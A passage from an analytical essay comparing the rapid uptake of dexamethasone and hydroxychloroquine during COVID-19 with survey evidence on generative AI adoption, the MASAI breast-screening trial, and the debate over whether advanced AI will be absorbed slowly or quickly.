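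Other countries moved quickly too. *A learning health system approach to the COVID‐19 pandemic* reports that use at 22 American hospitals rose immediately around the time the results appeared as a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by a journal. Publication in a journal made no further difference. But not all American hospitals had stocked up. In the four days from 16 June, demand through one large purchasing group rose by 610%, and the share of orders manufacturers could fill fell from 97% to 54%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cheap steroid in shortage after being posited as potential COVID-19 treatment*.

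### An unproven drug that spread faster

Hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria and autoimmune diseases such as lupus, had spread even faster three months earlier. It acted against the virus in laboratory tests, and a small, non-randomised French study seemed to show a benefit. The FDA authorised it for emergency use in hospitals on 28 March and withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, the day before the dexamethasone announcement.

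In late March 2020, 87% of American COVID-19 patients on ventilators received hydroxychloroquine or a close relative, according to Zalocusky, Rizzo and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of Treatment Patterns for Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19*. Prats-Uribe, Sena and colleagues (2021), in *Use of repurposed and adjuvant drugs in hospital patients with covid-19*, found that one Spanish hospital group gave hydroxychloroquine to 85% of all its COVID-19 patients. Outside hospitals, American pharmacies filled 222,000 new prescriptions for these drugs in March 2020, up from 31,000 a year earlier. Bull-Otterson, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Hydroxychloroquine and Chloroquine Prescribing Patterns by Provider Specialty*, report that specialists who rarely prescribed the drugs, notably eye doctors, anaesthetists and heart specialists, wrote about 76,000 of these prescriptions, up from 929.

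The two drugs had much in common. The table's usage figures come from *Trends in COVID-19 cases and clinical management in Veterans Health Administration*, which covers the US government's hospitals for veterans.

| | Dexamethasone | Hydroxychloroquine |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent need, with no proven alternative | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap, simple and familiar | Yes | Yes |
| Official backing | Guidance on the day of the result | Emergency authorisation |
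| Evidence when use took off | Large randomised trial showing fewer deaths | Laboratory tests and small studies |
| Share of inpatients treated, March 2020 | 3.7% | 55.3% |
| Share of inpatients treated, August 2020 | 52.4% | Under 1% |

Many of the doctors who prescribed hydroxychloroquine for covid-19 didn't claim that it worked. For *Outside any therapeutic trial prescription of hydroxychloroquine for hospitalized patients with covid-19* (2022), Bosquet, Affo and colleagues surveyed French hospital doctors in May 2020. Of the 400 who replied, 45% had prescribed the drug outside a trial. Only 14% of these prescribers said they did so because it seemed effective, while 57% said there was no alternative and 51% said they were following a decision made with colleagues. The odds of prescribing were eight times higher in departments with a written procedure for the drug. Departments that already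 favoured it were probably more likely to write one, and fewer than a quarter of the doctors approached took part. Still, a procedure that gets doctors to use a good drug would probably also get them to use a bad one.

Doctors also gave up hydroxychloroquine quickly. Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*, report that its use in American hospitals fell from almost half of patients in March to about 7% in May. The FDA had warned in April about heart problems, but results from the large trials were not yet available. Doctors had used the drug for COVID-19 for only a few weeks, so they had no long habit to break, and no specialty's income depended on it.

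Rules may have helped as well. New Jersey required a positive test before a pharmacist could dispense the drug for COVID-19, and Sweden introduced a temporary regulation. *A temporary regulation to manage an impending shortage* reports that prescriptions in Stockholm had returned to normal by late April. But new prescriptions also returned almost to normal across the United States by May, even though several states had only advised caution.

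### Which conditions can policy create?

Governments can't ensure that the next useful treatment will be a cheap pill that every doctor already knows. They also can't safely create the urgency of a pandemic, or make it possible to tell within 28 days whether a treatment saves lives for every disease. A trial of a drug that prevents strokes over ten years can't produce a clear result in three months, however well researchers run it.

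Governments can pay for large trials inside ordinary hospitals, and this may be the most useful lesson from dexamethasone. When the result came out, staff at many British hospitals had already given the drug as part of the trial. Most COVID-19 research was much less useful. Glasziou and colleagues found records of more than 8,000 randomised trials, of which 17% had reported results by early 2022. Researchers had registered more than 250 trials of hydroxychloroquine by August 2020, many of which were too small to settle anything and competed for the same patients.

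Governments can also stock a promising drug before the trial result is known and prepare guidance to issue on the day the result is announced. The wording of the guidance seems to matter. The June alert noted that the trial had not used dexamethasone in pregnant women. Närhi and colleagues found that 54% of pregnant women with moderate or severe COVID-19 received a steroid, compared with 88% of other women of similar age. Doctors may also have feared for the baby, so clearer advice might not have closed the whole gap.

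Hospitals adopted dexamethasone quickly but did not always use it carefully. About 15% of British patients with no record of needing oxygen still got a steroid, roughly the same share as before the trial results indicated possible harm. Patients over 80 were less likely to get one than younger patients who were just as ill, even after adjusting for frailty. But hospitals were right to act on a press release in June, because a pooled analysis of several trials confirmed the benefit in September.

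The rush to hydroxychloroquine was more harmful. American pharmacies filled about 266,000 more new prescriptions in March and April 2020 than in the same months of 2019, for a drug that can disturb the heartbeat and that people with lupus depend on. Doctors who waited for a randomised trial spared their patients the risk to the heart. They also treated patients through the first wave without knowing that dexamethasone would have saved some of them, but they waited only three months to find out because the trial was so large.

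## How fast has AI been adopted so far?

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or computer code on request. Like dexamethasone in 2020, it was cheap and needed little new equipment, because most people already had a phone or computer that could run it. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* that 61.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it in the second quarter of 2026, up from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024. The figures come from a national online survey of about 5,000 people each quarter and include anyone who reports using it for any purpose. In a separate series, they report that 54.8% used it outside work.

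In an earlier paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet. They counted from the first mass-market version of each: the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Computers reached about 20% of adults after three years and 70% after 22. The internet took about seven years to reach 60%. Generative AI passed 60% after about three and a half years.

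Much of this lead came from use outside work, where the low price mattered most. The first IBM PC cost more than $1,500, while ChatGPT has a free version. At work, generative AI at first spread about as fast as the computer had. The comparison also depends on the starting date, as it did for hybrid corn. Several popular home computers went on sale in 1977, before the IBM PC, and a few companies sold AI writing tools before ChatGPT.

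The survey figures are also reported to more decimal places than their accuracy justifies. Bick and colleagues first estimated late-2024 use at just under 40%, then revised it to 45%. That revision is nearly a third as large as the rise they have measured since.

### Why the figures for firms disagree

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million. Until November 2025 it asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A builder who used ChatGPT to write advertisements could fairly answer no. The Bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the share answering yes jumped from about 10% to about 18%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Most of that jump must be due to the new wording, so the figures from before and after the change aren't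 directly comparable.

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the latest six surveys in the release of 22 October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% used AI. The share was 33.5% for firms with 100 to 249 employees, 27.9% for those with 50 to 99, and between 21% and 24% for every smaller group. The largest firms had been at about 30% in February. (The next figures may not be fully comparable either. Because of an executive order, the Bureau now asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI".)

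Willison's chart also shows that a few months of data can mislead. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the same survey with a title about adoption "trending down". It showed that use by the largest firms had slipped from about 14% to 12%. A year later, those firms were adopting AI quickly.

Other researchers get much higher figures for the same date. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys for late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

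All three can be right. For example, an economy might have 95 small firms with five workers each and five large firms with 500 each. If 19 of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI, then 23% of firms use it, but those firms employ 70% of all workers. If half of their workers use it, 35% of all workers do. Most American firms are small, so a count of firms mainly describes small firms, while a count of workers gives large ones much more weight.

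Managers may also not know how much their staff use AI. In Britain, 55% of working people told the Office for National Statistics in mid-2026 that they used AI for work or education, while only 35% of firms with ten or more employees reported using it. Some of that gap comes from people who use AI to study, but some probably comes from staff who use free tools without telling anyone at work.

Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to businesses, measures AI adoption by payments rather than survey answers. More than half of its business customers paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The blog calls these customers "all businesses", but firms that use Ramp are probably quicker than most to buy new software. Payment data also leave out free tools and AI built into other products, and they count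 a firm with one subscription the same as a firm where everybody has one.

The highest figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which reports that 69% of the firms surveyed used AI. The survey covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The paper also notes that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten.

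### How deeply people use it

Many people use AI without relying on it. Over two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of American users use generative AI every week, but only a quarter use it every day. That makes about 15% of adults daily users. A Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026 found that half used AI at work and 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce as daily adoption hits record* (2026).

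The survey by Bick and colleagues makes it possible to follow use from access to results. The last three figures in this table come from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| United States, second quarter of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which it helped | 6.3% |
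| Working hours it saved | 2.2% |

If people who used AI in the past week worked the same 40 hours as other workers, AI helped them for about 6.4 hours and saved them about 2.2. These figures are workers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In an early 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at estimating their own speed.

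In the FRED Blog's figures, the share of workers using AI in a given week rose from 28.2% to 39.2% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and the share of hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. Both grew by just under 40%, so the time saved per user hardly changed. The share of hours in which AI helped grew somewhat faster, from 4.1% to 6.3%. Most of the growth therefore came from new users, and the figures only partly support the blog's suggestion that existing users are relying on AI more heavily. However, new users may save less time than experienced ones, which would hide some improvement among people who started earlier.

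Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they regularly used AI for. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only one out of six. The task where AI was most common was reading documents to gather technical information, at 61%.

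The kind of work people do doesn't fully explain who uses AI. Researchers have scored occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and those scores predict that 61% of medical secretaries would use it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that only 16.8% do, and points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% used it, about twice the predicted share. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that they learned on one task and then tried others. Enthusiasts also tend to start early, so enthusiasm may explain part of this pattern. But the researchers found a similar pattern outside work among people whose jobs had pushed them towards AI, where enthusiasm is a less likely explanation.

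AI use is also shallow in British firms. The share of firms with ten or more employees that use AI nearly tripled, from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. But the average number of AI technologies per adopting firm rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, and just 10% of adopters told the Office for National Statistics that they used AI extensively. In 15% of firms, more than half of the staff used AI in their daily work.

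Companies have more recently begun to use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as finding and fixing a software bug. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports results from the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey. Among respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey also found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and "scaling" can mean many things, so the rise among large organisations is more informative than the level.

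### What holds firms back

The British government interviewed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April 2026 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026) and published the results on 29 October. The table's figures come from Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). Some of them are from an analysis by Dwelly, a lettings company that develops its own AI.

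| Position on AI | Previous survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Use it | 16% | 32% |
| Plan to use it | 5% | 6% |
| No current plans | 29% | 24% |
| Consider it irrelevant to the business | 51% | 38% |

The share of firms that thought AI had nothing to do with them fell the most. So some of the doubling probably came from owners changing their minds about whether AI was relevant, rather than from long-standing plans. The share of firms with plans is small and barely moved, which may mean that firms go from having no plans to using AI within a few months. It's much easier to move that quickly with a free chatbot than with a new factory.

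Firms at different stages of adopting AI cite different obstacles. Among firms planning to use AI, 78% cited limited skills or limited understanding of what to use it for, as did 67% of those already using it. Among non-adopters, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return. The survey doesn't show whether non-adopters with no business case are making a mistake, like the mill owners near Mumbai who didn't count faults in their cloth, or are right, like the Nebraska farmers on dry land.

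Lack of skills may also be less of a barrier than 78% suggests, because a firm can want its staff to know more about AI without having put off using it. When the ONS asked firms whether anything had prevented or delayed their use of AI in the last three months, 41% reported no barriers. Lack of expertise was among the most common barriers the other firms reported, but even among firms with 100 to 249 employees, where it was especially common, only about 18% reported it.

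### Effects on productivity and jobs

Yotzov and colleagues asked the executives how AI had affected their firms over the past three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, which is about the share of working hours that American workers think AI already saves them.

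British adopters reported more positive results. In the government survey, half reported higher productivity, though they called the increase modest, and 24% reported lower costs, compared with 9% who reported higher ones. But adopters made up 32% of businesses, so only 16% of all businesses reported higher productivity from AI. That is closer to the result of the executives' survey, in which up to 11% of all firms had seen some effect.

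Executives could easily miss a small gain. Suppose workers save 2.2% of their hours and the firm turns all the saved time into extra sales. If sales per employee normally rise or fall by 5% a year for other reasons, the gain would not be visible in the accounts. In practice, some of the saved time probably goes into longer breaks or better work that the firm doesn't charge for.

The productivity J-curve, in which firms invest now for gains that appear later, gives more reason for hope, but it applies only to firms that are reorganising, and most aren't. In a Census supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 64% of firms using AI said they had changed nothing about the business in order to use it, as Tabarrok reports. Another 15% had trained staff, and 15% had built new ways of working. The firms that changed nothing resemble the factories that replaced a steam engine with one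 large motor and kept the shafts. AI may need less reorganisation than electricity did, since 85% of the firms using generative AI used it to write or edit documents and email, but in that case the gains may also be small.

The supplement found little effect on jobs. In all, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and the rest were about evenly split between increases and decreases. Only 10% of adopters said AI had taken over a task that an employee used to do. But among the adopters that said this, the share reporting that it had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years.

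Statistics for whole industries are harder to interpret. The St. Louis Fed reports that industries with more AI use have had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States. But productivity would probably have grown faster at software companies than at restaurants anyway, so this doesn't show that AI was the cause. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, found no relation between an industry's exposure to language models and the jobs it created and lost up to early 2026. They point out that their model predicts this result if AI spreads gradually, but that the result would look the same if AI had no effect on jobs.

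### Inside the AI laboratories

The companies that build AI use it much more than their customers do. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average they used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and thought it made them 50% more productive. Yet more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to it. In February 2026, when Anthropic asked 16 technical staff about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, their median estimate of the productivity gain was 100%.

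These people were judging their own company's product, and METR's study of programmers shows that such estimates can be far off. Still, the laboratories have advantages over a typical firm. Their staff can program, get new models first, and have colleagues nearby who know how to get good results, which matters if much of the skill is tacit. They can also often test in minutes whether a piece of code works, whereas an accountant who asks AI for tax advice may have to wait for an audit to learn whether it was right.

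### Reading breast scans

Breast screening is one of the few uses of AI where researchers have measured the benefit in a large randomised trial. In most European programmes, two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual double reading or a new procedure in which AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk examinations, and two read those with the highest score.

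The main question was how many interval cancers there would be, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Many of them are cancers that the screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
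| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the true figure could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the procedure if they could rule out a 20% increase, so it narrowly passed.

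The evidence that AI saves radiologists' time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saves lives. The trial didn't measure deaths. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, in groups of almost equal size, but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screenings would probably have found some of the other 65, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need.

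Some programmes started using AI before the final results were in. The Copenhagen region brought it into routine screening in late 2021, and a Stockholm hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI in 2023. In a German study of more than 460,000 women, radiologists at 12 screening sites could choose whether to use AI for each examination. The British government has been more cautious. In February 2025 it announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, and kept two human readers as the standard. AI has spread one hospital or region at a time, without the sudden national change that followed the dexamethasone result.

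Both approaches are defensible. A region short of radiologists gains a lot from AI and can go back to double reading if its results get worse. Britain may reasonably want to know whether a Swedish result holds for other software and other groups of women, though MASAI was already a large trial. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI would offer little of the main benefit found in Sweden, which was saving second readings.

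### Fast and slow stages

Individual trial has been the fastest stage of adoption. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, most American adults had used generative AI, which required little more than curiosity. Firms have also been quick to start. A logistic curve fitted to the British figures for September 2023 and June 2026, with a ceiling of 100%, has a speed (b) of about 0.5, compared with 0.14 for electric motors in American factories.

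That comparison overstates AI's adoption, because a British firm counts as a user if one employee has a chatbot, while Devine's figures measure the share of factory power that motors supplied. The share of working hours in which people use AI is a fairer match. It reached 6.3% in three and a half years, while motors took 17 years to reach 5%, so AI has spread fast even by this stricter measure.

Deeper use of AI has grown more slowly than the number of users, and most firms have barely begun to reorganise around it. Where mistakes can kill, as in breast screening, it has also taken a long time to prove that AI works. The MASAI trial's final results came almost five years after the first women joined. Faster computers could not have shortened the trial much, because the researchers had to wait two years after each screening to see which cancers it had missed.

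## Do past lags predict how fast society could absorb advanced AI?

Society has absorbed a technology once its institutions have reorganised around it. Most American adults have used generative AI, but few firms have changed how they work because of it, so society has absorbed very little of it so far. Earlier technologies took decades to be absorbed. Those lags may not apply to AI, because it might redesign workplaces, train staff and fill in regulators' forms, which a technology like the electric motor couldn't do.

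How well past lags predict the spread of AI depends largely on how capable the AI is. The most capable kind would be strong artificial general intelligence (strong AGI), meaning systems that can do virtually everything people do, as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply. Electricity is a weaker comparison for strong AGI than for a chatbot. People disagree mainly about whether strong AGI will come soon and whether the world outside the laboratory would still slow it down.

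### Limits at every stage

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that society will absorb AI slowly. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but think its transformative effects will take decades. They present this as the median outcome and don't assign probabilities to it. They divide progress into four stages, each with its own limits. The table adds the limits from slides that Narayanan made for a World Bank talk.

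| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods | They crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | AI that can do a task often can't do it reliably |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Users need time to learn, and safety takes time to prove |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change | Many people have to agree and reorganise |

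Their last stage is closer to absorption than to diffusion in the usual sense of a method's spread.

The limits on how fast AI can spread are tightest where errors do the most harm. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that a complex model can fail in ways its makers didn't foresee. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

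The stages also depend on each other, because developers learn from use. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of testing had to stay small enough to be safe. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, Scott Alexander and colleagues object that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If AI could learn from as little experience as a teenager, they argue, the decades-long feedback loop would disappear.

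That answer works well for learning but less well for proving safety. Suppose human drivers cause one death in every 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a new self-driving car is no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles of driving without a death, however quickly the software had learned. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take six years. A fleet of 20,000 would take under four months, but a careful company wouldn't put that many unproven cars on the road.

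### What Narayanan and Kapoor added later

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI keeps improving rapidly. Many readers had taken their earlier essay to mean that AI itself would stop improving. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effects depend on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day.

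This figure is weaker evidence than it first appears, because use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that selects a thinking model automatically. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from users having to choose the model from a menu. The company removed that obstacle with one update, much as a new default made American doctors prescribe generic drugs, but few barriers to absorption are that easy to remove.

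Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI tends to speed up work that was no longer the bottleneck. Earlier technologies have already delivered many of the easy gains, and the remaining work is slow because of rules or the need for agreement. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology, at great cost. Competition can also cancel out the gains. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write twice as many documents, neither client is better off.

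Software is a useful test because it has few regulatory barriers and programmers took up AI quickly. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering the product to users. AI mainly speeds up the writing. Suppose a project is 30% deciding, 40% writing and 30% delivering. If AI cut the writing time to nothing, the project would still take 60% as long as before, and the team could complete 67% more projects. That would be a very large gain by the standards of most technologies, but far smaller than the speedup in writing code suggests.

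Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on jobs is less convincing. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But companies may not answer candidly, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI affects employment mainly by slowing hiring, which doesn't appear in layoff records.

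By November 2026 their position had become more of a plan for change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They criticise both people who ignore these bottlenecks and people who treat them as permanent. For example, if AI finds promising drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, the next step is to ask whether the trials could be quicker. Their forecast of slow absorption therefore depends partly on whether governments and professions will reform, which past lags can't settle.

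### Why AI might spread differently

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarises a view common among people who work on AI safety. They expect AI to do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, which would quickly lead to systems far more capable than any person. They expect those systems to transform the world very soon afterwards, rather than over decades.

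One argument for that last step is that most of the equipment is already in place. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) points out that AI runs on existing digital networks and that people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach American farms after it reached the cities, because the farms needed new power lines. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in the comparison, but it is right that AI can spread over networks that already exist.

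A bolder argument is that AI could itself do the work of adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, attributes versions of this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tom Davidson, who have written about how AI might speed up its own progress. A capable enough system could learn on the job, fit in with how an organisation already works and solve problems with its own installation. Factory owners had to rearrange their plants around the electric motor, but AI might adapt to an existing office as a new employee does.

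Companies can also copy a trained AI. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the case for slow adoption, cites the writer Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that Google could one day make a million copies of AI systems equivalent to its star engineers, with their judgment and tacit knowledge intact. It also raises the possibility that AI could spread without established organisations changing at all, because new firms could build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals, as Uber took customers from taxi companies while ignoring the rules those companies had to follow.

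Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project make the related point that the boldest adopters set the pace and the most cautious matter little. They regard crime prediction and sepsis tools as outdated technology from the 2010s, when a hospital had to buy a special system and train its doctors to use it. Doctors now open a chatbot without asking the hospital. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

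Narayanan and Kapoor read the evidence on doctors differently. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The 76% and 12% figures are too far apart to describe the same behaviour among similar doctors. Even the higher figure wouldn't show that hospitals had reorganised, though a doctor who quietly checks a treatment plan with AI may still change what happens to the patient.

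### AI research without wide adoption

The most important argument for rapid change hardly depends on how quickly most organizations adopt AI. According to the AI Futures Project, the adopters that matter most are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories are expert users, face little regulation and can try a new model the day it is ready. If AI greatly speeds up their research, it could become far more capable while most hospitals and factories still use it only for simple tasks such as writing emails. The laboratories could then use this AI to overcome other obstacles, including regulations.

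Narayanan replied to this kind of reasoning in a September 2026 note about a chart of automation at Anthropic. He expects that even when AI does every task somebody can specify, people will remain essential for the work between tasks, which is hard to define well enough to hand over. He also warns that researchers who use similar models may pursue similar ideas, in which case each could produce more while the field as a whole learned more slowly.

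The less work people must still do, the more research can speed up. If they must do a share h of the original work at the original speed, research can speed up by at most 1/h. That limit is 1.7 times when the share is 60%, as in the software example, 10 times when it is 10%, and 100 times when it is 1%. So even if Narayanan is right that people remain essential, he could be wrong that progress won't jump.

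Results so far don't settle this question. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. A laboratory might also progress quickly on the parts of AI research that are easy to check, but have to wait for people on the rest.

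### Which causes of delay would AI remove?

AI would help most by shortening the time that evidence takes to reach the people who need it. Balas and Boren estimated that a treatment takes 15.6 years after its landmark trial to reach half of patients, including 6.3 years for the evidence to reach reviews, papers and textbooks. AI that read every trial on the day it came out and told every doctor about it could eliminate those 6.3 years, but that would shorten the lag by only 40%, to 9.3 years.

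To shorten the lag further, AI has to affect what happens next. Suppose that, of the 9.3 years, doctors overlook the treatment for 3.1, hospitals spend 3.1 reorganising to provide it, and insurers and regulators spend 3.1 deciding whether to allow and pay for it.

| What changes | Before textbooks | After textbooks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.3 years | 9.3 years | 15.6 years |
| Evidence reaches everyone at once | 0 | 9.3 years | 9.3 years |
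| AI also stops doctors overlooking it | 0 | 6.2 years | 6.2 years |
| AI also halves the time hospitals need | 0 | 4.65 years | 4.65 years |
| Insurers and regulators also decide at once | 0 | 1.55 years | 1.55 years |

The three equal parts are invented, so the totals aren't forecasts. The table also assumes that the parts happen one after another. If a hospital reorganises while it waits for an insurer, speeding up only the shorter of the two saves no time.

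The 15.6 years also exclude the time spent on the trial. If a trial takes five years, the 4.65-year lag in the table becomes 9.65 years when counted from the start of the trial, and the trial takes up more than half of that. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents researchers from doing more testing by computer simulation. More simulation might eliminate some trials, but researchers would first need trials to show that the simulations predict what happens to patients.

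AI could also help people notice what they have been missing. The Indonesian seaweed farmers ignored the size of their pods for years, then responded when researchers gave them a table of their own results. Photographing each pod with a phone might provide similar information for a whole village. But a person or the AI would first have to think of photographing the pods, because a model trained on the farmers' records could not learn about pod size from them.

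Tacit knowledge has usually spread only as fast as people could teach it in person. Once an AI system had a skill, copying the system would remove that limit. However, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations never write down much of what their staff know, so AI can't learn it by reading. AI would have to learn it in the workplace, at least the first time. Physical skills such as putting in a central line would also need a robot, or a person the AI could coach.

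When people forget or put off a practice, an AI agent that acts for them is likely to help more than one that reminds them. Doctors already override many safety alerts, and AI could easily add more. An agent that ordered fertiliser at harvest or prepared the right prescription would work more like a default. The farmer would still need money to pay for the fertiliser, and someone would have to notice when the default was wrong.

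Conflicts of interest could become worse. The football makers of Sialkot relied on their cutters for advice about a new die, and the cutters stood to lose perhaps a tenth of their pay if it was adopted. An owner with a capable AI adviser could have worked out the savings in a minute. But workers who help to install AI may be worried about losing their jobs, and they know things about the work that the owner doesn't. Strong AGI might remove the problem for the owner by doing the work itself. Workers would then oppose AI through politics instead, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists organised campaigns against AI among the things that could slow it.

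The two sides differ most on how much reorganisation would slow adoption, which probably varies by industry. AI can rewrite procedures and convert old software, so an insurance office might reorganise much faster than a factory that needs a new building. AI might also supply the reliable managers whom the mill owners near Mumbai couldn't find, although an owner who trusted only his male relatives might not trust software either. If owners did trust it, well-run firms could expand and drive out the others, which would considerably strengthen the argument about new firms.

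In other organisations, slow decisions are more of an obstacle than a shortage of skilled work. Eight of the staff interviewed for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) described inertia at charities and similar bodies that were interested in AI. Many of these organisations ran one pilot after another and seldom moved on to regular use. Their committees worked far more slowly than AI changed, and some had seen earlier digital projects fail. The caution was partly deliberate, since staff also doubted whether AI was compatible with neutrality and the trust of the people they served. More capable AI could make up for limited expertise, but it can't resolve a board's doubts about whether the organisation ought to use it.

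Rapid progress can even be a reason to wait, as it was with tractors. Suppose an AI system costs a firm $100,000 to install and then saves it $10,000 a month. If a version that costs half as much to install is four months away, waiting loses $40,000 in savings but cuts the installation cost by $50,000. The firm should wait, and if the next version is always four months away, the firm may keep waiting. This matters less for a chatbot, which costs almost nothing to replace.

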